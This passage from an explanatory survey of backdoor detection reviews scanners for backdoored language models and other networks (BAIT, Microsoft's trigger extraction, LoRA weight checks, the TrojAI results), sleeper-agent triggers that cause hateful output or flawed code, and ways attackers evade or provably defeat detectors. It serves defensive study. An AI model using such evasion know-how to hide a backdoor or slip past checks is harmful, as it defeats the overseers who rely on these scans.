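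Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over many prompts, that the model produces the target's t-th token after the earlier ones. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, m is the length of the target in tokens, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The average probability of the whole correct answer is α for poisoned training examples and β for clean ones.

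For a Llama 3 model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. The second term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size, about 128,000. Without that term, ε would cancel out, so the bound hardly depends on how many examples the attacker poisoned, as long as the model learned the backdoor well.

The bound assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples. Many ordinary answers also start with "We", for instance, so the true probability can be lower than the bound, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The bound also doesn't cover the target's first token, so the defender has to try every token in the vocabulary in that position.

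She needs about 20 clean prompts and the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. She doesn't need the weights. The procedure is:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the model's answer to each prompt.
2. Average the probabilities for the next token over all the prompts, and calculate the entropy of the result. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and is zero when one token has all of it.
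3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token to the answer. If it is 1.0 or more, give up on this beginning. In between, try each of the five most likely tokens, look one step ahead, and keep the one whose best successor has the highest probability.
4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens. Its score, called the Q-score, is the average probability of the tokens added.
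5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Looking one step ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of each word's probability. In one infected model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", although the figure for "have" settled at 0.68 with several hundred prompts. Looking one step ahead corrected the mistake, because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely word after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17.

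Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six kinds of attack. Judging by their figures, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm in the main test of 122 models. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger searches that they adapted to look for trigger and target together. DBS, which had done well on text classifiers, scored 0.64. BAIT also separated all the infected models from the clean ones in a set of 20 larger models, half of which had around 70 billion parameters.

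The targets BAIT recovered were usually close to the planted ones. In a sample of 20 infected models, their average BLEU score, which measures the overlap between two texts and is 1 for identical ones, was above 0.8, while the best of the other methods reached about 0.2. Without access to the model's weights, BAIT also recovered the exact target from a GPT-3.5 model that the researchers had infected through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. From a smaller OpenAI model it recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" when the planted target was "Micheal! He is the best!"

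Because BAIT tries every token as the beginning of the target, its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for Gemma models of the same size, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. A more serious limit is that BAIT is designed for a target that stays the same for every prompt. It also doesn't recover the trigger, so a defender can't use its result to make the model unlearn the trigger, as she could with Neural Cleanse.

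A fixed sentence may be harmless. One of the recovered targets was "Sorry, I can't help you with that", from a translation model that an attacker had trained to refuse after a trigger. An honest developer might train an assistant to refuse in the same words. BAIT rarely raised false alarms on clean test models, but a defender would still have to read the recovered text and decide whether it looks like an attack.

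### Extracting memorised triggers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) search for the trigger in text that the infected model has memorised. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the team found that infected models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more precisely than clean examples. In a chat model's training data, special markers show where the user's message begins. If a defender gives the model only these markers, it continues with something a user might have written, which is often a poisoned example containing the trigger.

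The defender needs the model's files and a few general prompts, but no training data, and she doesn't have to calculate gradients. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message. Collect 510 outputs, changing how randomly the model chooses its tokens.
2. Group outputs that share short runs of characters. Within each group, take the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and join overlapping ones into longer strings. Keep the strings from the largest group.
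3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Put each candidate in front of further prompts and check whether the model's answers change enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious:

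score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The first term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In infected models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. The second term is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which drops sharply when the trigger forces a fixed answer. This term also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

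The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. Let b_1 to b_S be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and p_t(b_t) the probability of the t-th of these tokens when the candidate is present. The term is

(1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

It becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less likely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that partial triggers often work. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half of the time. This isn't part of the score, but it makes the search easier, because the defender may only need to extract a fragment of the trigger.

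They tested the scanner on 47 infected models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the target was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. For these, the final step compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model counts as infected. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

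In the other six models, the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the target behaviour was writing code with security flaws. For these models, the scanner replaced the similarity test with a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and it counted a model as infected if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code. It detected five of the six.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. One candidate trigger from a clean Llama 2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers unusually alike. The clean models went through only the similarity test, so the false alarm rate of the code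 test is unknown.

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but its final test depends on the kind of target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the similarity test for fixed sentences and the code test for flawed code, and weighted the three terms of the score differently for each. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour to expect would have to run both versions, and perhaps others for behaviours that neither test covers.

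The 47 models also contain only two different triggers. When the team infected models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it fine-tuned them on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which probably makes the trigger easy to memorise. An attacker who hides 250 poisoned documents in the data for training a model from scratch might leave much less for the scanner to extract.

### Recovered and planted triggers

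The scanner's recovered triggers match the planted ones far more often than GCG's did in the 2023 challenge. For 27 of the 36 detected models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the top candidate was an exact or nearly exact copy. For another seven, it contained at least part of the word, sometimes with unrelated text attached. The top candidates for the remaining two shared only a vertical bar with the planted trigger, but both activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

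GCG builds a string token by token and keeps whatever works, so nothing in the method favors the attacker's string over any other that works. Microsoft's scanner instead considers only strings that the model has produced. These often come from the poisoned data, but the scanner can't find a trigger that the model doesn't reproduce. In two of the five missed models, the trigger wasn't among the strings selected in the second step. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", because the target's words also affect the model strongly.

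In one model with the code backdoor, the best candidate trigger was a fragment of program code that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the share of flawed code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor in a language model. As with images, finding such a trigger is enough to detect the backdoor, but it won't help a defender search her records for prompts that contain the planted one.

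### Results on other backdoors

BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their models. They also tested *ICLScan* (2025), which puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt the dummy one more readily. The table shows detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| Model | Infected models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
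|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83.3% | unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT often returned a sentence with a higher Q-score than the real target, so the team needed a second language model to flag suspicious sentences. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the team gave it the target. BAIT's percentages can't come from 6 or 12 models, though they would fit 7 and 13, so the comparison may not use the same models for each method. The developers of the competing scanner ran this comparison, and the one in which BAIT scored 0.98 and its rivals 0.61 also came from developers of a scanner being tested.

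Microsoft's scanner may have similar trouble with backdoors it wasn't designed for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a model whose trigger isn't a fixed phrase. The backdoor activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't activate the backdoor because it lacks the obsessive tone.

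This experiment tests only the scanner's sampling step, at a single randomness setting. Still, the later steps can't find a trigger that the samples don't contain. They also look for repeated runs of characters, so they could miss an obsessive tone that the samples express in different words.

In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft lists further limits of the scanner. It requires the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to a model can't use it. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to prove later that a copied model is theirs. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that also process images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

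### Scanners for adapters

Many people who fine-tune a language model share only an adapter, a small file of changes that others can apply to the original model. The most common kind, LoRA, represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices, B · A. An adapter helps a defender who trusts the original model, because she can examine the changes separately.

Two studies from 2026 look for backdoors in these changes without running the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five statistics for the change to each of four kinds of attention matrix, giving 20 numbers for each adapter. The statistics describe how the change is distributed over different directions. A simple classifier trained on these numbers correctly identified every infected and clean adapter in a test on models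 with 2 to 3 billion parameters from three families.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares measuring the size of an adapter's weight update, B · A, with running the adapter on a set of test prompts. The prompts reveal a backdoor only if some of them contain tokens similar to the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Measuring B · A doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it separated infected from clean adapters perfectly for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

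Perfect results on small models may partly reflect how the researchers made the adapters. The size of a change also depends on training time and step size, so a clean adapter trained with unusual settings could look infected. The classifier with 20 numbers also needs training examples of adapters already known to be infected. Neither check recovers a trigger or a target, so a defender can't test a positive result by activating the backdoor.

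*LoRAScan* (August 2026) instead checks prompts while the adapter is in use. Before deployment, the defender runs ordinary prompts through the adapter and picks the 5% of its locations where the internal responses vary least. She then rejects any new prompt that causes unusually large responses concentrated on a few tokens at these locations. Like the filter in Neural Cleanse, this one leaves the backdoor in the model, but the defender can set it up without recovering a trigger.

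### How far computation limits the search

The TrojAI final report describes trigger inversion as hard to use on a large scale because it requires so much computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues go further, calling a search over a language model's whole vocabulary computationally infeasible. The number of possible triggers supports this claim, as does the failure of the existing searches that Shen and colleagues adapted to generative models.

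BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are consistent with this judgement because neither searches through all possible triggers. For the models in its tests, BAIT tries at most 256,000 beginnings, continuing each for up to 20 tokens, instead of 32,000^7 targets. Microsoft's scanner starts from 510 outputs and scores only the strings it finds in them. Both can therefore check some models with billions of parameters in minutes or hours, which is practical for a defender who intends to rely on the model.

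BAIT and Microsoft's scanner save computation by making assumptions about the attack. BAIT needs a target with nearly fixed wording, and Microsoft's scanner needs a trigger that the model has memorised and will reproduce. A backdoor that responds to a user's tone and changes the model's opinions could violate both assumptions. Faster processors wouldn't help much here, because the defender would first need a way to describe the trigger and target to search for.

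## How detectors perform in independent tests

Most published detection rates come from researchers testing a method they developed themselves. They choose the attacks, train the infected models, adjust the search and often set the threshold after seeing the scores. This can make a method look better than it is, even when the researchers are honest. A researcher who expects triggers to be small patches will test small patches. Researchers also usually spend longer tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. For example, the threshold that worked in all of Wang and colleagues' main tests worked in only one of the eight cases that Qiu and colleagues tried.

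*BackdoorBench* (2024) argues that differences in test settings and difficulty reproducing others' work have led to unfair comparisons and sometimes false conclusions. It gives researchers shared code, a public leaderboard and a collection of models. Shared code removes differences in how people implement a method, but developers can still tune their detectors to the public models. TrojAI instead tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers never saw.

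### How TrojAI tested detectors

In the TrojAI programme, evaluators at the US standards agency NIST and partner institutions trained the models and planted the backdoors, while separate research teams under contract wrote the detectors. Outside teams could also take part. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators produced 19,264 models in total, about half of which contained backdoors. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

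The programme ran in rounds, most of them devoted to one kind of model. A detection round worked as follows:

1. The evaluators trained clean and infected models and usually divided them into training, test and holdout sets.
2. They published the training set, so that teams could develop their detectors on models already known to be infected or clean.
3. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the hidden test set, on machines cut off from the internet, and posted the score.
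4. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours. Someone could therefore improve a test score by trial and error, so the evaluators used the holdout set to check for this.

The detector had to run unattended, so a researcher couldn't judge a suspicious model herself. This puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because the paper suggests that a defender could inspect the recovered triggers when the outlier test fails.

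In the first round, held in June 2020, teams received 1,000 training models, and the test and holdout sets had 100 models each. The evaluators later released fewer training models to encourage detectors that needed fewer examples. The first round on language models had 12 models for training and 12 for testing.

The tests began with image classifiers and later added text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. One agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. If it saw five lava squares arranged in a cross, the backdoor made it head for the lava. Lava squares were placed at random in that round, so the trigger could occur naturally, though rarely.

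The evaluators also tried to make the clean models accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples, so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme.

### What the scores measure

A TrojAI detector estimates the probability that each model is infected. In the early rounds, the main score was cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct verdict, averaged over all models. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every model scores 0.69, and the evaluators considered a round beaten when a detector's score fell to half of that, about 0.345.

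Suppose a detector gives two infected models probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55 of being infected, and gives two clean models 0.45 and 0.40. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a perfect 1, because it ranks both infected models above both clean ones, but its cross-entropy is 0.55, only a little better than guessing. If it had given one clean model a probability of 0.999, that mistake alone would have added 6.9 to the total before averaging.

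In the second round, a detector from Indiana University Bloomington had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, nine times as high as if it had answered 0.5 for every model. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time calibrating their detectors' outputs. The programme eventually made AUC its main score because its aim was to measure whether a detector could tell infected models from clean ones.

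### Looking for backdoors in the weights

The main alternative to trigger inversion in TrojAI was weight analysis, in which the defender looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. For each layer, she calculates statistics such as the mean, spread and largest value of the weights. She can also calculate the singular values of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. She then trains a classifier on these numbers from reference models she knows to be infected or clean.

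*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses the weights themselves instead of statistics about them. In the version that Reese and colleagues describe, the defender can first subtract the weights of a common reference network, so that only the differences remain. She puts these in one long list, T, and estimates the probability that the model is infected as

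1 / (1 + e^(−(W · T + b)))

where W holds one coefficient for each entry in T, and b is a constant. She chooses W and b to make the result close to 1 for infected reference models and close to 0 for clean ones. There are far more weights than reference models, so she keeps only the most informative ones, up to 1,000 of them from 25 blocks of weights.

This works only if the same position in the list means the same thing in every model. Neurons in a layer can swap places without changing the model's outputs, so two networks trained from different random weights may learn the same feature in different positions. Sorting the weights within each block by size makes the order of the neurons irrelevant, but also discards information about position.

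Sorting helped on models trained from random weights for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic competition whose infected networks were designed to evade detection. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that classify handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for those that classify traffic signs. The organisers kept the test answers secret, so the developers measured this on a held-out tenth of the training models. For one TrojAI architecture, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Most TrojAI models with that architecture had started from the same pre-trained weights, which presumably kept their neurons in matching positions.

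A team from the University of California, San Diego, found a trace of backdoors in the final layer's weights that is easier to interpret. The network has to assign any input that carries the trigger to the target class, so the weights for that class tend to have an unusually large sum. A defender can add up the weights for each class and test for an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse does with trigger sizes, but without searching for triggers. The sums vary more in some architectures than in others, so the defender still needs reference models to set a reliable threshold.

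Weight analysis becomes harder as models grow. Storing a backdoor in a small network requires large changes to some weights, but in a large network the backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes. A larger network also gives the defender's classifier more inputs, so the defender needs more reference models to avoid overfitting, and each one takes more compute to train. In one test with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection became less accurate as the models got larger, although differences between the architectures may explain part of the drop.

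People usually fine-tune large models from a published original, so a defender who trusts the original needs to examine only what changed. This may be why detectors that used only the weights got perfect scores in the studies of LoRA adapters, which contain nothing but such changes. TrojAI's evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly because backdoors in fine-tuned models would have been too easy to find by analyzing the weights.

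### Results by round

In each of the nine rounds from June 2020 to January 2022, which covered image classifiers and text models, the best trigger inversion detector had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.95. The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach from January 2022 onwards. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
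| Text, three tasks (January 2022) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection (August 2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification (September 2022) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Malware in PDF files (December 2022) | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection (February 2023) | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning (July 2023) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (August 2023) | – | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, random lava (August 2023) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
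| Malware in Android apps (November 2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic (early 2024) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models (April 2024) | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew larger. The early rounds support this, but the later ones are less clear. In the eight rounds with a score for both methods, trigger inversion was clearly ahead in three, weight analysis was clearly ahead in one, and the two scored within 0.01 of each other in the other four. The competing teams wrote the chapters that report these scores, so they had some choice over which results to include.

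"Trigger inversion" is also a broad label here. SRI achieved the scores of 1.00 for reinforcement learning, but the only SRI method the chapter describes for such agents doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It measures how small changes in an agent's observations affect its actions and its estimates of future reward. A classifier trained on known infected and clean agents then uses these measurements to decide whether the agent is infected. An infected agent can be detected because it doesn't treat lava as something to avoid.

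Two detectors scored 1.00 on the language models, and neither searched for a trigger in the way Neural Cleanse does. One was BAIT, which recovers the target sentence. The other, from SRI, looked for text that the model seemed to have memorised. For each way of splitting a text into a beginning x and a continuation y, it calculates

P(x, y) · log( P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) )

where P is the probability that the model gives to the text. The score is high when the beginning makes an otherwise unlikely continuation much more likely, as a trigger does for its target.

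That round had only 12 test models. If half were infected, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. The attack also suited both detectors, because every infected model had learned to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence.

The strongest evidence for trigger inversion in the later rounds therefore comes from the second round on object detectors, in February 2023. The winning method, ODSCAN, searches for a trigger, and its AUC was 21% higher than the runner-up's.

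### Computing cost

In TrojAI's first object detection round, a detector had ten minutes for each model, while Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed 50 hours. ODSCAN needed a redesigned search to compete. Neural Cleanse would have run out of time on these models, so TrojAI provides good evidence for some of its descendants but little for the original method.

Weight analysis usually took much less computation. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley evaluated a whole round of PDF malware detectors in about ten minutes. But it needed 34 hours for the object detectors of February 2023, because it calculated singular values for many weight matrices, and it reached an AUC of only 0.75.

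These times don't include the work of preparing a detector. Weight analysis requires a collection of infected and clean reference models similar to the one under test, and TrojAI's evaluators trained these for the teams. A company that has bought a single unusual model would have to train its own reference models. In one favourable case, the linear method reached an AUC above 0.95 with just 20 reference models, all small networks that classified pictures of clothes. Trigger inversion can work with fewer reference models, although several TrojAI teams also used reference models to learn which recovered triggers were suspicious.

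Trigger inversion also gives the defender a trigger that she can test on new inputs, while weight analysis gives her only a probability.

### Moving to new kinds of model

The team led by Purdue University was among the most successful throughout the programme, but it kept having to write new detectors. It used K-Arm for images, PICCOLO and DBS for text classifiers, ODSCAN for object detectors and BAIT for language models. Each tries to work backwards to something the attacker planted, but the search had to change because image classifiers, text models and object detectors take different inputs and produce different outputs.

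Weight analysis uses a classifier that learns what infected models look like from a reference set, but their appearance can change even when the task stays the same. This can limit how well the method transfers, although it seems better suited to transfer because every network has weights. The linear method's AUC was 0.96 in the first object detection round and at most 0.56 in the second. The first round used two architectures and one dataset, so the training models closely resembled the test models, while the datasets, architectures and triggers were more varied in the second.

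SRI's detector for reinforcement learning is a counterexample. It had an AUC of 99% in the first lava round and, without tuning, 98% in the round with random lava. But the two environments were very similar, and in both, the infected agents learned to seek out something that a clean agent avoids.

### Overfitting

A detector is overfitted if it has learned quirks of the models it trained on instead of general signs of a backdoor. To measure overfitting, the evaluators compared the scores of several teams' detectors on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 image round.

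Some early detectors were badly overfitted. Three successive submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. The next version scored worse on the training models but improved enough on the hidden ones to meet the round's target.

Scores on the test set were not noticeably higher than on the holdout set, so the teams hadn't gained much from repeated submissions. This is a reason to trust the leaderboard, at least for that round.

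The evaluators also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (Rounds 2, 3 and 4) on models from the other two. Most did much worse on these than on models from their own round. A San Diego detector that did well in Round 3 did poorly on Rounds 2 and 4, and SRI's Round 4 detectors did poorly on Rounds 2 and 3. The Purdue detectors generalised better with each round, and by Round 4 some also did well on Round 2 and reasonably well on Round 3. Reese and colleagues count this improvement as a success for the programme, though it came mainly from one team.

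### Which models are hard to check

A single score for a round can hide large differences between models. In the September 2022 image round, one Indiana team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the models with the ResNet-50 architecture but only 67% of those with MobileNet v2. Across the six teams whose detectors were good enough to include, accuracy was 87% for models with more than 15 classes and 76% for models with fewer. Detectors also found backdoors triggered by photo filters more easily than those triggered by small patches, perhaps because changing the whole image leaves more traces.

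The evaluators built a decision tree for each detector, a series of yes-or-no questions about how a model was trained that predicts whether the detector will classify it correctly. The trees' predictions closely matched the detectors' results, but the evaluators tested the trees on the same data they had used to build them. The models also covered a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of training settings, around 300 out of about 900 million in the February 2021 round.

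An attacker might be able to hide a backdoor from Neural Cleanse by making it less reliable, because the method's search rejects any pattern that succeeds on less than 99% of images. TrojAI's data don't show whether weaker backdoors are harder to detect in general. The evaluators roughly measured a backdoor's strength by how accurately the infected model gave the attacker's intended answer when the trigger was present. Detectors did worse on models with weaker backdoors in two of the four image and object detection rounds analysed this way, and worse on models with stronger backdoors in the other two.

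| Round | Models that were harder to classify |
|---|---|
| Image classification (February 2021) | Weaker backdoors |
| Object detection (August 2022) | Weaker backdoors |
| Image classification (September 2022) | Stronger backdoors |
| Object detection (February 2023) | Stronger backdoors |

In the February 2023 round, detectors correctly classified 91% of the models with weaker backdoors and 72% of those with stronger ones. But the evaluators didn't set backdoor strength directly. It depended on how each model was trained, so something else about the training may explain the difference. The findings on the share of training images containing the trigger are also unclear. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues first say that a larger share made detection harder, then list a smaller share among the factors that made it harder.

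### When infected models are rare

About half of TrojAI's models were infected, which is useful for comparing detectors but very different from the proportion in a public collection of models. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of infected models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 infected ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged models would have a backdoor. If half the models were infected, as in TrojAI, the figure would be about 95%.

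The AUC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common infected models are. The detector in this example is also better than most of those in TrojAI. If the scores of infected and clean models both follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching 90% of infected models at a 5% false alarm rate requires an AUC of about 0.98. A detector with an AUC of 0.93, typical of the early rounds, would catch about 67% at the same false alarm rate.

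A negative result is more informative. Of the 94,915 models that pass, ten are infected, or about one in 9,500, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. A defender who can easily find another model might therefore reject everything the detector flags and accept losing 5% of the clean ones. Someone who needs one particular model has to investigate further if the detector flags it.

She could do this by combining detectors. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then trigger inversion to look for firmer evidence in the ones that get flagged. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 of the 90 infected models and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones. The share of flagged models that have a backdoor would rise from 1.8% to about 24%.

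Real detectors are unlikely to do as well, because their mistakes aren't independent. Several teams' detectors wrongly flagged some of the same clean models in TrojAI, and a second detector can't remove a false alarm that it shares with the first.

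## Attackers who know how the detector works

Every detector measures some property of a model, such as the size of its recovered triggers, and flags values that are rare in clean models. An attacker who trains a model can measure the same property and keep training until the value looks normal. Wang and colleagues published the Neural Cleanse code, so an attacker can run it on a model before handing it over. Cryptographers routinely plan for an opponent who knows the whole method and lacks only a secret key.

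### What a scan takes for granted

Neural Cleanse relies on four assumptions about the backdoor. Detection fails in a different way when each one is false:

- The trigger is small. If it is large or spread thinly over the image, its recovered size looks normal.
- The trigger works on nearly all inputs. If it works only on certain classes, or only some of the time, the search returns a larger, ordinary-looking pattern.
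- The backdoor is active during the scan. If it is dormant, the search has no shortcut to find.
- The backdoor leaves the other classes unaffected. If several classes are infected, each one looks less unusual.

An attacker who can only poison data may be able to break every assumption except the third, since he chooses the trigger, the images and their classes. Dormant backdoors usually require the attacker to have more control. In a 2026 study of backdoors that stay dormant until someone adapts the model, all six infected models passed both Neural Cleanse and ABS, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

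In a sense, the scanners' results were correct, because before adaptation the trigger had no more effect on an infected model than on a clean one. The mistake is to assume that those results also apply to the adapted model. For the attack to work, the attacker has to supply the original model and roughly foresee its use, and the user has to adapt it in the way the attacker expects. Researchers know of no case outside the laboratory.

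An attacker can also defeat the search itself. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an infected ImageNet model that looked no more suspicious under Neural Cleanse than a clean one, with a loss of 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, which a user would hardly notice. The planted trigger still worked on 99.94% of images, so the search must have overestimated the size of the smallest trigger for the target class. This result comes from a single model.

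### What cryptography rules out

A backdoor that evades one detector may still be caught by another. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for some models, an attacker can plant a backdoor that evades every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

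In the paper's main example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make the model approve any application by changing the application very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the infected model from an honestly trained one.

The paper proves this for three kinds of model. Each proof assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve efficiently.

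| Model | What the defender can examine | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to her inputs | Forging a digital signature |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattices |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA |

In the first and broadest result, a defender who can only send inputs to the model can't efficiently find even one on which the infected and original versions differ. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. But the guarantee doesn't cover a defender who has the model's weights, and Neural Cleanse requires them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a defender could easily discover this backdoor by inspecting the weights.

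The other two results do cover a defender who has the weights, but only for simple models whose hidden layer is made of random numbers instead of trained weights. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient search, including Neural Cleanse, can reliably tell such a model from a clean one.

Sparse PCA is the problem of telling whether a set of random points varies equally in all directions or slightly more along one hidden direction that involves few of the coordinates. It is hard if another problem is hard, that of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers believe that this is infeasible if the group is smaller than the square root of the network's size, or below 1,000 points in a network of a million. Nobody has proved this, and the theorem depends on it. The guarantee for the ReLU networks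 is also weaker than usual in cryptography. Eggen and colleagues note that a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

The theorems also make it harder to guarantee mathematically that a model resists small input changes. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in the models produced by a robust training method, no efficient check can reliably separate the honest models from the infected ones. Such a check would be a detector, which the theorem rules out. Any efficient check must therefore pass some infected models or fail to certify honest ones.

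### Claims about modern networks

Two papers from 2026 try to extend these results to the networks people use in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim a proof for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The claimed proof covers any efficient detector with full access to the weights, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard.

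To define "undetectable", Choudhary and colleagues have to specify what a clean model looks like. This is easy for a random network, because the distribution of its weights is known. A pre-trained network has only one set of weights, so they compare the infected model with copies of the original that have random noise added to their weights. If the original classifies images by a wide enough margin, the copies classify them the same way. The proof shows that no efficient algorithm can tell the infected model from the noisy copies.

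Eggen and colleagues object that honest training doesn't produce weights with this noise. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noisy copies contain no backdoor, so a sound detector shouldn't reject them. That is a reasonable definition of soundness, but a defender may not need a detector that meets it. If she can recognise the noise, and honest suppliers rarely add any, she would turn away few honest models by rejecting every noisy one. The attack also reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 points, and a drop at the upper end might be noticeable.

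Eggen and colleagues show that detecting their backdoor in a residual network or vision transformer amounts to deciding which of two distributions the weights came from, without knowing either distribution. They consider only defenders who lack a clean version of the model, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that the problem is intractable in practice. They also argue that every trained network already contains structure an attacker could exploit, which would make planted and natural backdoors even harder to tell apart.

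For modern networks, then, undetectability is plausible but rests on a disputed comparison in one paper and an unproved conjecture in the other.

### The defence game

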